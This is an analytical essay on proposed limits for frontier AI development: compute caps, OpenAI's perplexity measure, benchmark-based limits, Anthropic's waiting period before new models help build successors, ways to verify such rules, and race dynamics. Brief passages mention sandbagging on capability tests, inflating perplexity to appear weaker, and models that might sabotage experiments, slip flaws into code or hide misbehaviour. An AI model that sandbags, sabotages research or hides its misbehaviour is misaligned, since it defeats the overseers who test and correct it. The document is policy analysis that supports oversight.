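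Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes from this that if training runs had not grown, the measured gains would have been much smaller. A cap stops the largest runs from growing, so it might well slow efficiency gains too. This is a point in favour of compute caps, but the evidence is thin. The experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, hundreds of millions of times less than the cap in the example. Ho also observes that capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and better data would still help under a cap.

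A fixed compute cap would still slow development considerably, but it would not stop it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If efficiency also triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold. Under a cap, only efficiency would keep growing, and effective compute would take about two and a half years to grow as much as it now does in one. If efficiency grew sixfold a year instead, it would take just under two years.

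### Capability added after pretraining

All this assumes the cap counts the right operations. If it covers only pretraining, a developer can move its effort to post-training, and OpenAI has already made a similar shift for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* explains that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model. It also reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some tests.

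Drafters can close part of this gap by counting every stage of training. Distillation would remain a problem, because it can transfer much of what a large model learned to a small one. Ho's example is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* would address this by tracing all the computations that contributed to a model's output, including those of earlier models. That works in principle, but an inspector would have to reconstruct years of records, some of them held by companies that sold data to the developer.

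A count of training operations leaves out the operations that a finished model performs when someone uses it. A reasoning model can do better on a hard problem by performing more of them, and a company can run thousands of copies on one project. Epoch AI's *Publications* page reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. An agreement could limit the operations used for each answer, but a company could get round that by splitting a job into more questions. A limit on total use would also restrict ordinary customers.

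### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A measure of what training produces, rather than what goes into it, would automatically account for gains in efficiency. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed one on 22 November. Mowshowitz reports that a METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, thought it better than compute alone for this reason, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency.

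Before each token of a test text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate log-perplexity, a tester takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that did come next, reverses the sign, and averages the results over the text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here N is the number of tokens and p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token. A model that predicted every correct token with certainty would score zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers normally do, each score corresponds to a typical probability (a geometric mean) for the correct token.

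| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| about 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
| about 0.76 | 47% | a model that began to solve open mathematics problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | further "transformative capabilities" of an unknown kind |

The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of its training data, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. Pachocki says he chose this text because OpenAI relies most on the figures it produces. He leaves out GPT-2 and GPT-3 because their training data makes their skill at predicting code a poor guide to their general ability.

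Pachocki's case for the measure is mainly historical. OpenAI has tracked prediction error on held-out text for years, and new abilities have kept appearing as it fell. His most striking example is mathematics, where OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. When it switched to a model that scored about 0.76, groundbreaking results started to come out one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, because people in that field have also missed simple ideas for years. A measure of prediction would register the resulting jump whether people or AI models had made the discoveries.

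He expects more such surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not propose either figure as the limit, which would also depend on other measurements. The limit would lift once monitoring reached a milestone, but IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. A precise score would be of limited use if developers could argue indefinitely about the milestone that lets them exceed it.

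Developers can forecast perplexity, a practical advantage that critics have mostly overlooked. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, describes a team that published a prediction of 2.252 for a model's error before training it. A developer can also test the model repeatedly during training and stop when it comes close to a limit. However, the finished Marin model did better than forecast, which would be an overshoot if the forecast had been the limit.

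### What OpenAI's own figures leave out

The published series also contains strong evidence against relying on perplexity alone. Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, mostly through post-training and the shift to reasoning. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have permitted nearly all of that progress. Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity.

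He also admits that nobody knows the floor, the lowest score a model could reach. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, so no model can predict it perfectly. The floor matters for where to put the limit because it determines how much of the avoidable error a given drop in score removes. Going from 0.99 to 0.91 and from 0.76 to 0.68 both lower the score by 0.08. If the floor is 0.60, the first drop removes about a fifth of the avoidable error and the second removes half. If the floor is 0.40, the second removes less than a quarter. Pachocki expects smaller improvements to mean larger leaps in intelligence near the floor, but a regulator would not know how near the floor a model was.

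A low average error can also hide a serious mistake. Veličković (2026), in a preprint from Google DeepMind, warns against blindly trusting perplexity when choosing between models. He gives the example of a model that must copy a very long string of digits and gets only the last one wrong. As the string gets longer, that error has less effect on the average, so the score approaches perfection even though the model has failed the task.

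### Tokens of different lengths

Models from different companies are also hard to compare, as David Manheim pointed out on the day of the proposal in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). Each developer has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and Anthropic's produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Shorter tokens are easier to predict. For example, a model that has seen "unbeliev" can predict "able" with near certainty. Anthropic's models therefore get lower scores per token, and a simple comparison would place them closer to a shared limit than their capabilities justify.

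An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Model A has an error of 0.76 per token, and its tokens average four bytes (a byte is one character of ordinary English text or code). Model B has an error of 0.60 per token, and its tokens average three bytes. B looks much stronger because its error per token is lower, but dividing by token length gives an error per byte of 0.19 for A and 0.20 for B, so A is slightly the better predictor. A rule against models with an error below 0.70 per token would forbid B and allow A.

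Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had made no specific proposal and that adjusting the scores was not hard. They are right about the adjustment, as *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* describes existing corrections that divide by characters or by bytes. Manheim's complaint was more about fairness. He thinks people who want a common rule in good faith shouldn't leave their competitors to explain why the rule needs adjusting.

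The same issue may affect OpenAI's own graph. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the figures don't correct for a new tokenizer OpenAI adopted after GPT-4. If its tokens were 5% longer on this code, an equally good predictor would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. Some of the apparently flat period could then be an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord has also questioned whether the graph's shape reflects real progress. Mowshowitz doubts it is an artefact but acknowledges the test text is small. OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the scores per byte.

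### What a shared secret test would repair

Suppose an independent body kept a large collection of text secret, ran every company's models on it, and reported the error per byte. Measuring error per byte would remove the effect of the tokenizer. Using the same text for every model would mean that nobody had to compare a score on OpenAI's code with a score on another company's code. And because the text was secret, companies could not train their models on it, at least at first.

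The collection would still favour some developers. A company that trains heavily on software will look stronger if the test is mostly code than if it is mostly medicine or law. The testers could mix many kinds of text, but they would have to decide how much each kind counts, and every company would have an interest in that decision. Prediction error may also put models in the wrong order when they differ in other ways. Patel, a researcher describing his own work, used it to predict how a varied group of models would rank on reasoning tests. The predicted ranking had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true one, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Another method he devised reached 0.81. This is one researcher's result, but it suggests that prediction error is more trustworthy for following one company's models over time than for comparing rivals.

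The test text would also become less secret with use. Unless a company hands over its model, the testers have to run the text through the company's computers, where someone could keep a copy. Similar passages may already be in the training data. The testers could use newly written text each time, but more and more new text comes from AI models, and other models may predict that text easily.

A company could also make its model look worse than it is. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the capabilities a company cares about. In principle, it is easy. A developer could alter the model's output so that every real prediction loses a tenth of its probability to meaningless tokens. The model would still rank the sensible choices in the same order, but its log-perplexity would rise by about 0.105. A model at 0.69,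 inside the range that worries Pachocki, would appear to be at about 0.795.

Testers with full access to the model could find and undo this trick. They would have more trouble if a company had deliberately left some kinds of text out of pretraining and taught the model about them later. Manheim agrees that sabotage on a known text would be trivial, but he thinks perplexity is harder to manipulate than most plausible alternatives. That seems right under ordinary competitive pressure, since companies have spent years trying to lower this number and it has tracked real progress. A legal limit would instead reward a high reading, and nobody has seen how the measure behaves under that incentive.

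### Scores on tests and long tasks

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with scored answers, measure capabilities more directly. Their scores reflect the effects of post-training and reasoning, and legislators can understand what the tests are for. But models soon reach the top scores. Pachocki notes that by about the time of GPT-4, models had largely exhausted the benchmarks used in the GPT-2 and GPT-3 era. Once every leading model scores close to 100%, a test can't distinguish a model that is slightly better from one that is far better.

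Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one scale, so that harder tests can replace exhausted ones. It is probably the best candidate for a general capability limit, but a single figure leaves out differences that matter. In September, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top overall score of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. In software engineering, Fable scored 167 and Astra 164. An overall limit of 165 would have stopped Astra and allowed Fable, although Fable was better at programming, which is a large part of AI research.

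The scale itself also changes. Epoch AI had good scientific reasons for moving the index to a new statistical method on 4 November, but a treaty that named a score would have to specify the version. Two weeks later, Epoch AI published a trial of six models, including the two at the top of the index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee. A high score evidently doesn't mean a model can take over someone's job, so a limit tied to the index might take effect well before the danger it was meant to prevent arose.

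Task length offers a more natural scale. METR takes tasks that skilled people have timed and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, which it calls the time horizon. This scale has no upper limit, but testers can run out of tasks long enough to use it. To measure a horizon of a month, they need many month-long tasks and people to do them. Fifty tasks of 160 hours each, with three people attempting each one, would take 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of one person's work. If models improve quickly, the tasks could be too easy by the time the collection is finished.

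The time horizon and the Capabilities Index also show progress only once a model has the capability, as METR (2026) points out. That is early enough for a rule about releasing a model to the public, but too late for a rule against building it. Testing partly trained versions would help somewhat, but post-training or better tools may later raise the score of a model that has already passed.

Developers may also train a model to do badly on tests on purpose, which is called sandbagging. The AI Futures Project, which suggests measuring capability with something like Epoch's index plus private benchmarks, expects auditors to be able to detect this. Auditors could briefly train the model on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities, and use AI models to search the company's research records for signs of sandbagging. The search would need far more access than running a test.

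### What a usable measure must do

A developer must be able to tell, before or during training, that its model is approaching the limit. Outsiders must be able to measure the model without relying on the developer's word, and the same number should mean roughly the same thing at every company. The measure has to include capability gained after pretraining and during use. Developers must not be able to lower the number without giving up real capability, or the limit will mostly reward them for manipulating the number. The people who maintain the measure also need a way to update it without reopening the whole agreement.

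The hardest requirement to meet is that the number has a known connection with danger. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. Pachocki says much the same, and a figure in FLOP is no better a guide to capabilities. Whoever sets the first limit will therefore be guessing, which is why Scher and colleagues would start low.

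Combining measures would make evasion harder. Developers could agree to stop for review when they reach a set level of training compute, error per byte or score on private tasks, whichever comes first. If each check misses a dangerous model 30% of the time and the misses are independent, all three would miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each check also stops 10% of harmless models, the combination would stop about 27% of them. In practice, the misses would not be fully independent, since a company that hides a model can evade every check at once.

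Stein-Perlman rejects limits on the capability of individual models. He wants to restrict AI research itself, because better methods would otherwise accumulate while the limit was in place. He would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models, as a waiting period does.

The AI Futures Project would use capability measurements to adjust other rules. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. If measured progress were still too fast, the government would raise the minimum shares. This is a better use of an imperfect measure than a fixed cap, because regulators could reverse a mistaken adjustment a few months later. It still wouldn't protect against a sudden jump in capabilities between measurements.

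The group's preferred long-term rule would limit danger directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible catastrophe, and the law might allow no more than 1% a month. A company could keep developing if it had made its models safer, which a cap based on any of the capability measures would not allow. But the estimate would depend on the assessors' judgement, since no instrument can measure this risk. The group warns that companies would pressure the assessors to give low estimates, and that a hostile government could misuse such a rule more easily than a limit on computing power.

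## Can the use of AI to build better AI be given a speed limit?

Amodei's waiting period would keep a strong new model out of AI research for a time. Regulators wouldn't have to choose a safe level of capability, but they would still have to decide which models the wait applies to, what those models could be used for in the meantime, and how to detect a company that started early.

### How one model helps to build the next

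*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into finding ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. A model that does any of these better than its predecessor lets the company build the next model sooner, and that model may be better still at research. Each round can then take less time than the one before. The loop slows down if good ideas become harder to find, or if the company runs short of chips to test them on.

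Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's use of AI has grown. From 2023 its staff copied short pieces of code out of chatbots. From 2025 agents wrote and edited whole files, and today's agents run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. The last stage on the company's timeline, in which agents build and train the models, is dated "20XX?".

Amodei doesn't object to every use of AI to build better AI. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. He objects to full recursive self-improvement, and he offers the waiting period as a principled way to draw a line somewhere between the two.

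### How much AI already contributes

Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into its systems, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Tech Trenches cites another Anthropic measure, by which Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure different things, and none of them shows how much faster the models are improving, because engineers can write eight times as much code and still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

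The best outside estimate is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the present speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

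Staff reported much larger gains in informal polls. Those using the most capable internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company as a whole would gain far less. If AI made half of the work go 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, all the work together would go only 1.85 times as fast.

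The public evidence for acceleration is thinner. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, noted that Epoch AI's own index showed no recent speed-up as of August. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this doubt was reasonable for anyone who could see only released models, but that METR's data on unreleased models removes it. Acceleration may also have causes other than AI assistance with research. Epoch AI found that progress has sped up on three of four measures since 2023, but the cause seemed to be reasoning models, which have improved two to three times as fast as other models. To the extent that this is right, keeping new models out of research would slow progress less. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably played a large role in late 2025. It also warns that its index covers tasks that are easy to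 check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's estimate of how much AI speeds up its research, because the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would risk handing other companies a roadmap. That worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves outsiders to trust the company's wording. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible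 that the true figure was higher, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### What a wait does to the loop

Anthropic's own wait lasts 14 days. Its rule bars research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" but exempts safety and security work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reported that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. Amodei wants the law to start with a wait of 60 to 90 days and let an agency extend it substantially.

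Suppose a company needs *g* days to build each generation with the help of its newest model, and must wait *w* days before it can use the result. Each generation then takes *g* + *w* days, and the number of generations per year falls by a fraction *w* / (*g* + *w*).

| Wait | Generations a year if each takes 90 days | Generations a year if each takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.1 | 12.2 |
| 14 days | 3.5 (13% fewer) | 8.3 (32% fewer) |
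| 60 days | 2.4 (40% fewer) | 4.1 (67% fewer) |
| 90 days | 2.0 (50% fewer) | 3.0 (75% fewer) |

A fixed wait between generations has more effect as the loop gets faster. A company that cut the time it takes to build each generation from 90 days to 30 would go from about four generations a year to 12 without a wait, but only from two to three with a 90-day wait. The main attraction of the idea is that the rule tightens automatically in the situation that worries Amodei most.

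### Why the real slowdown would be smaller

The percentages in the table are upper bounds, because they assume that research stops until the company can use the new model. In practice, staff continue working with the previous model. If that lets them work at 80% of the speed the new model would allow, they complete 48 days' worth of work during a 60-day wait and lose 12. A 90-day generation then takes 102 days instead of 150, and the number of generations falls by 12% instead of 40%. A 14-day wait would reduce it by 3% and a 90-day wait by 17%.

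METR's figures allow a rough guess at the effect of a much harsher rule, one banning the company from using any AI during the wait. If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the company would still work at about 60% of its present speed without AI. A 60-day wait would then set the company back 24 days, and it would produce about 21% fewer generations of models. The true loss could be larger, because researchers already had some help from AI in the years METR used for comparison. The loss would also grow if each new model were a much bigger improvement on the last.

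Developers work on more than one model at a time. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, one in July, one in August–September and one in September–October. Under a 90-day wait, Anthropic couldn't have used the July model for capability research until October, about when the last of the three was finished. It might still have trained all three, but with help from older models. A company could also plan around the wait by having its next training method ready. It could then start a two-month pretraining run on the first day of a 60-day wait and lose almost no time.

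Häggström considers 14 days so short that he can "hardly find words for it". He supposes that Anthropic is six generations away from losing the ability to stop its models, and he generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. If the company kept working at 80% of full speed during the waits, the delay would be only about 17 days. Six waits of 90 days would add up to 540 days on Häggström's assumption, which is within the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. With 90-day generations and work continuing at 80% of full speed, the delay would be only 108 days.

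Häggström is right that a two-week wait barely slows the pace. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first small step. It makes more sense as a rehearsal, because Anthropic can find out whether its staff can keep a model out of one kind of research before Congress orders every company to try. A longer wait would not answer Häggström's deeper objection, which is that a company on course to destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

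A wait also gives people time to test a model before it influences its successor. If the model tended to sabotage experiments or slip flaws into code, 60 days of testing might reveal this while the damage was still easy to contain. The previous model can keep working during the wait without reducing this benefit much, provided that people have already tested it properly.

### Which models must wait, and from what day

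Anthropic's rule applies to a model that "advances the frontier". If the frontier is the best model in the industry, a company in second place would never have to wait. If it is the company's own best model, every small improvement might trigger a new wait. Amodei's version for the law covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", which brings back the problem of measuring capability. Mistakes would at least do less harm than under a cap, since a harmless model wrongly caught by the test would be kept out of only one kind of research, for 60 days.

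Companies could also avoid a required wait by improving their models in small steps. Suppose the wait applies to any model that gains five points over its predecessor on an agreed index. A company could make three improvements of four points each and gain 12 points without ever waiting. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed a full wait.

The end of training is hard to date because post-training can continue for a long time after pretraining. If a 60-day wait began when pretraining ended, it might expire before post-training was finished, and the company could use the final model as soon as it was ready. If the wait began with the final version, the company could use a nearly finished copy before then. A better rule would forbid capability research with any version from the moment it passes the threshold until 60 days after the final version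 is complete. Drafters would then have to specify which later updates restart the wait.

Such limits would also have to cover what the new model produces. Otherwise a company could have the new model write training examples for a smaller one, or grade its answers, and use the smaller model for research the same day.

### Where safety research ends

There is a good case for the safety exemption. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its systems, and that its own models did much of the finding. A rule that kept the best model away from such work would make the company more vulnerable to theft. Chan and colleagues add that safety research may be harder to speed up than capability research, because it is harder to measure whether a model has become safer, particularly if the model hides its misbehaviour.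 That is another reason for giving safety researchers the new model first.

But much research serves both purposes. Faster training code helps both a team that studies deception and a team that wants a stronger model. A method for finding why a model gives dishonest answers may also show why it gets mathematics wrong. Researchers developed training from human ratings partly to make models follow people's wishes, and it also turned chatbots into products millions wanted to use.

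Anthropic's rule depends on the research's purpose, which access logs can't show. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei suggests that an evaluator could judge whether the rule covers a project. An evaluator could do this more reliably with a list of exempt projects agreed before the model was ready than by arguing about each experiment afterwards.

Regulators could also let safety teams use the new model freely but bar the company from using anything they made with it in the next model's training until the wait was over. This rule would be much easier to check than one about intentions, because records can show what went into training. It would sometimes delay a real safety improvement, such as training data that makes the next model more honest, so an evaluator might need the power to approve such a change early.

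### Records that could show a breach

The data METR received suggest that a company already keeps most of what a checker would need. METR's list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes spending on AI agents over time, code changes across the company and in some research teams, computing use in many areas of training, and documents on research that AI did by itself. Chan and colleagues propose that companies also keep lists of what AI systems may do with and without human approval.

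The simplest evidence would be the access settings. If the pretraining team's accounts cannot reach the new model, the team has to go through someone else to break the rule. The team's use of that model during the wait should be zero, so even a small amount needs explaining. A checker should also look at the safety teams. If their use of the new model jumped tenfold in the first week while the pretraining team's use of older models fell, the pretraining work might have moved to them. And if the company labelled each code change with the model that wrote it, a checker could search the code for the next training run for changes the new model wrote.

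Logs would not expose a researcher who asked a friend on the safety team to put a question to the new model and then wrote down the answer, but interviews and whistleblower protection might. Such leaks matter less than they first appear to, because the loop gets its speed from thousands of agents working day and night, and that much activity would be very hard to hide from anyone who could see the bills.

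Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say that anyone checks Anthropic's 14 days, records which jobs touched the new model or publishes the record. For now, the public has only the company's word. Anthropic could fix this fairly easily, since METR already has a team embedded there.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, raises the wider objection that a speed limit would be hard to verify from outside. Amodei has offered SALT, the American and Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons, as a model for a speed limit. Those agreements capped missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The article adds that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. Anthropic conceded part of this in June,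 saying that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Verdict).

A breach of a waiting period would be even harder to detect from outside than a secret training run, because the company would be using permitted chips for permitted research, but with a model it was not yet allowed to use for that work. Only people inside the company could detect it. A national law can place inspectors there and punish a company that shuts them out, so a waiting period seems much better suited to domestic law than to a treaty between rivals.

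### Limiting AI's share of the work, or the chips

A law could instead limit how much research AI may lead. Chan and colleagues say policymakers may have to consider requiring a minimum level of human involvement. Automated researchers can produce more experiments and code than people have time to review, so there is a real danger that nobody will understand how a company built its model. A required minimum would address that danger directly. But METR heard that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people, so a cap on AI-led work would leave most of the present acceleration untouched. Companies could also evade a cap set as a percentage by naming a person as the leader of each project. A list of decisions that only people may make, such as starting a large training run, would be harder to evade.

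A cap on computing power for experiments would slow research whether the ideas came from people or from AI. METR found no sign of a significant computing bottleneck in the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding, and a cap would create one. Kokotajlo's guess that ten times as much computing makes AI research about three times faster implies that halving the computing would slow research by about 28%. That would be a bigger slowdown than a 90-day wait causes in the example where the old model keeps working at 80% of full speed. Checkers could also count the chip-hours, but they would still need to separate safety experiments from the rest, and researchers would look for ways to learn the same things from smaller experiments.

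Fist and Khan propose thresholds for particular kinds of automated research that rigorous analysis shows to be dangerous. When a company reached one, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips into safety research and into spreading AI through the rest of the economy. They argue that people who disagree about how far automation will go could still agree on such thresholds. That seems right, because someone who expects AI research to stall gives up nothing by accepting a limit that would apply only if it didn't. The difficulty is that nobody has yet done the analysis needed to set the thresholds.

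The choice between these limits depends heavily on how much a company slows down when it has to work with its previous model, and Anthropic's experiment could provide a first measurement. Evaluators could compare its capability teams' progress during each 14-day wait with their progress in the two weeks after it. One comparison would prove little, since research progress is uneven and two weeks is short. After five or six models, evaluators might know whether the older model does nearly as well. If it does, even a 90-day wait would slow the loop only slightly, and a limit on experiment computing would probably do more.

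## Would companies keep to a limit that a rival might break?

Any rule that slows the companies that follow it gives an advantage to a rival that breaks it. Axios described the AI race as a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain by holding back but each gains more by cheating on the other. Cheating is less attractive when the same companies compete month after month, because if one breaks a limit now, its rivals may stop keeping to it later. The strength of this deterrent depends largely on how soon the rivals find out.

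### How long can cheating stay hidden?

Suppose two companies decide each month whether to keep to a limit, and each gets a payoff that combines profit with safety. If both keep to it, each gets R = 3. If both break it, each gets P = 1. If only one breaks it, that company gets T = 5 and the other gets 0. In any single month, a company does better by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other keeps to the limit, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it.

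Now let the months continue, and let each company value next month's payoff at a fraction d of this month's. Cheating stays hidden for k months, after which the honest company gives up the limit for good. Permanent honesty is worth R/(1 − d). Cheating brings T for k months and P from then on, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P × d^k]/(1 − d). Honesty is at least as good when

d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, the companies can tolerate six months of hidden cheating, because 0.9^6 is about 0.53, but not seven, because 0.9^7 is about 0.48. If d is 0.8, they can tolerate only three months.

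A company can have a low d without being impatient. If a perfectly patient company sees a 10% chance each month that the race will end, it should value next month 0.9 times as much as this month. People who expect AI to start improving itself very soon have the most reason to want a limit, but a company that shares their expectation has less to lose by breaking one, because it thinks the race will end soon.

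A known end date causes a similar problem. If companies agree to pause for six months and it takes six months to detect cheating, nobody can punish it by ending the pause early. A short pause therefore needs either faster detection or a penalty that still applies after the pause ends.

The payoffs also depend on how dangerous a company believes the technology to be. Suppose it thinks a secret training run has a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster, which it counts as a loss of 30. That expected loss of 3 cuts its payoff from cheating from 5 to 2, which is less than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint. Such a company would keep to the limit as long as it trusted the others to. But a company whose chief executive thinks the danger is exaggerated still expects 5 from cheating, so checks and penalties have to be strong enough to deter the least worried member.

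### When one breach could win the race

The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the others can still catch up. Suppose a company that cheats has a one-in-four chance of gaining a permanent lead before the others discover it, and would then go on earning 5 a month. Its expected monthly payoff after discovery rises from 1 to 2, and with d at 0.9 the longest delay in discovery that still deters cheating falls from six months to three. If the chance is one in two, the expected payoff is 3, the same as for honesty, and even discovery after one month is too late to deter cheating.

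Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, analysed the extreme case, a race that happens only once. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, a loser gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ (mu). When μ is small, reducing safety affects a team's chance of winning more than its capability does.

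If every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the second team would gain too little by taking more risk to overtake it. A leader far ahead therefore takes every precaution, while one with a close rival takes almost none. A company that already has a lead can be more cautious, but a limit is harder to keep when a company could gain a decisive lead by cheating.

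With more teams, the leader usually has a smaller lead. With μ and e both at 1, the formulas give a 67% chance of disaster for two teams and 83% for five. Reducing enmity to e = 0.5 lowers the risk with two teams to 42%. Extra rivals can also increase the temptation to cheat in the repeated game, since a company that cheats may take customers from every company that keeps the limit. If three more rivals raised T from 5 to 9, the tolerable delay at d = 0.9 would fall from six months to two.

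Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about capability increases the danger. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the risk is 50% when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, and 67% when every team knows every team's capability. This is a reason to be cautious about asking companies to publish their perplexity scores, which would show each of them how close its rivals are. An inspector could still check compliance by confirming that a company is below a limit without revealing how far below.

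These percentages aren't forecasts, because they describe a one-off race. Real companies sell many models over many years, and no single model has yet decided the outcome. But the one-off race becomes more realistic as AI gets closer to building its own successors.

### Promises made, rewritten and withdrawn

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define thresholds of intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. This was very close to a common limit on paper, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged its own models. Outsiders could check whether a company had published a policy, but not whether it would stop when the policy required it. The commitments did little to restrict a company until it decided that it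 had crossed its own threshold, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released stronger models before the end of the year.

Some policies also included an exit clause. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. The clause would hardly deter rivals, unlike the punishment in the repeated game, because a careless rival loses nothing when OpenAI becomes less careful. It protects OpenAI from falling behind, and OpenAI decides when to use it.

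Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, but it later withdrew that promise altogether. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the February 2026 version of its policy replaced the promise with roadmaps of goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that one-sided commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argued in the policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Tech Trenches, though critical of the company, conceded that the logic was sound.

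The change hurt Anthropic's credibility somewhat but did not slow it down, and anyone could verify it by comparing the two documents. It fits the prisoner's dilemma well, since a company that wanted restraint gave up its promise when rivals did not match it. But Anthropic had promised to stop on its own, so the episode does not show whether it would have kept to a limit that its rivals had also accepted. Under the new policy, Anthropic still expects to delay a dangerous model when it has a significant lead, much as *Racing to the precipice* would predict.

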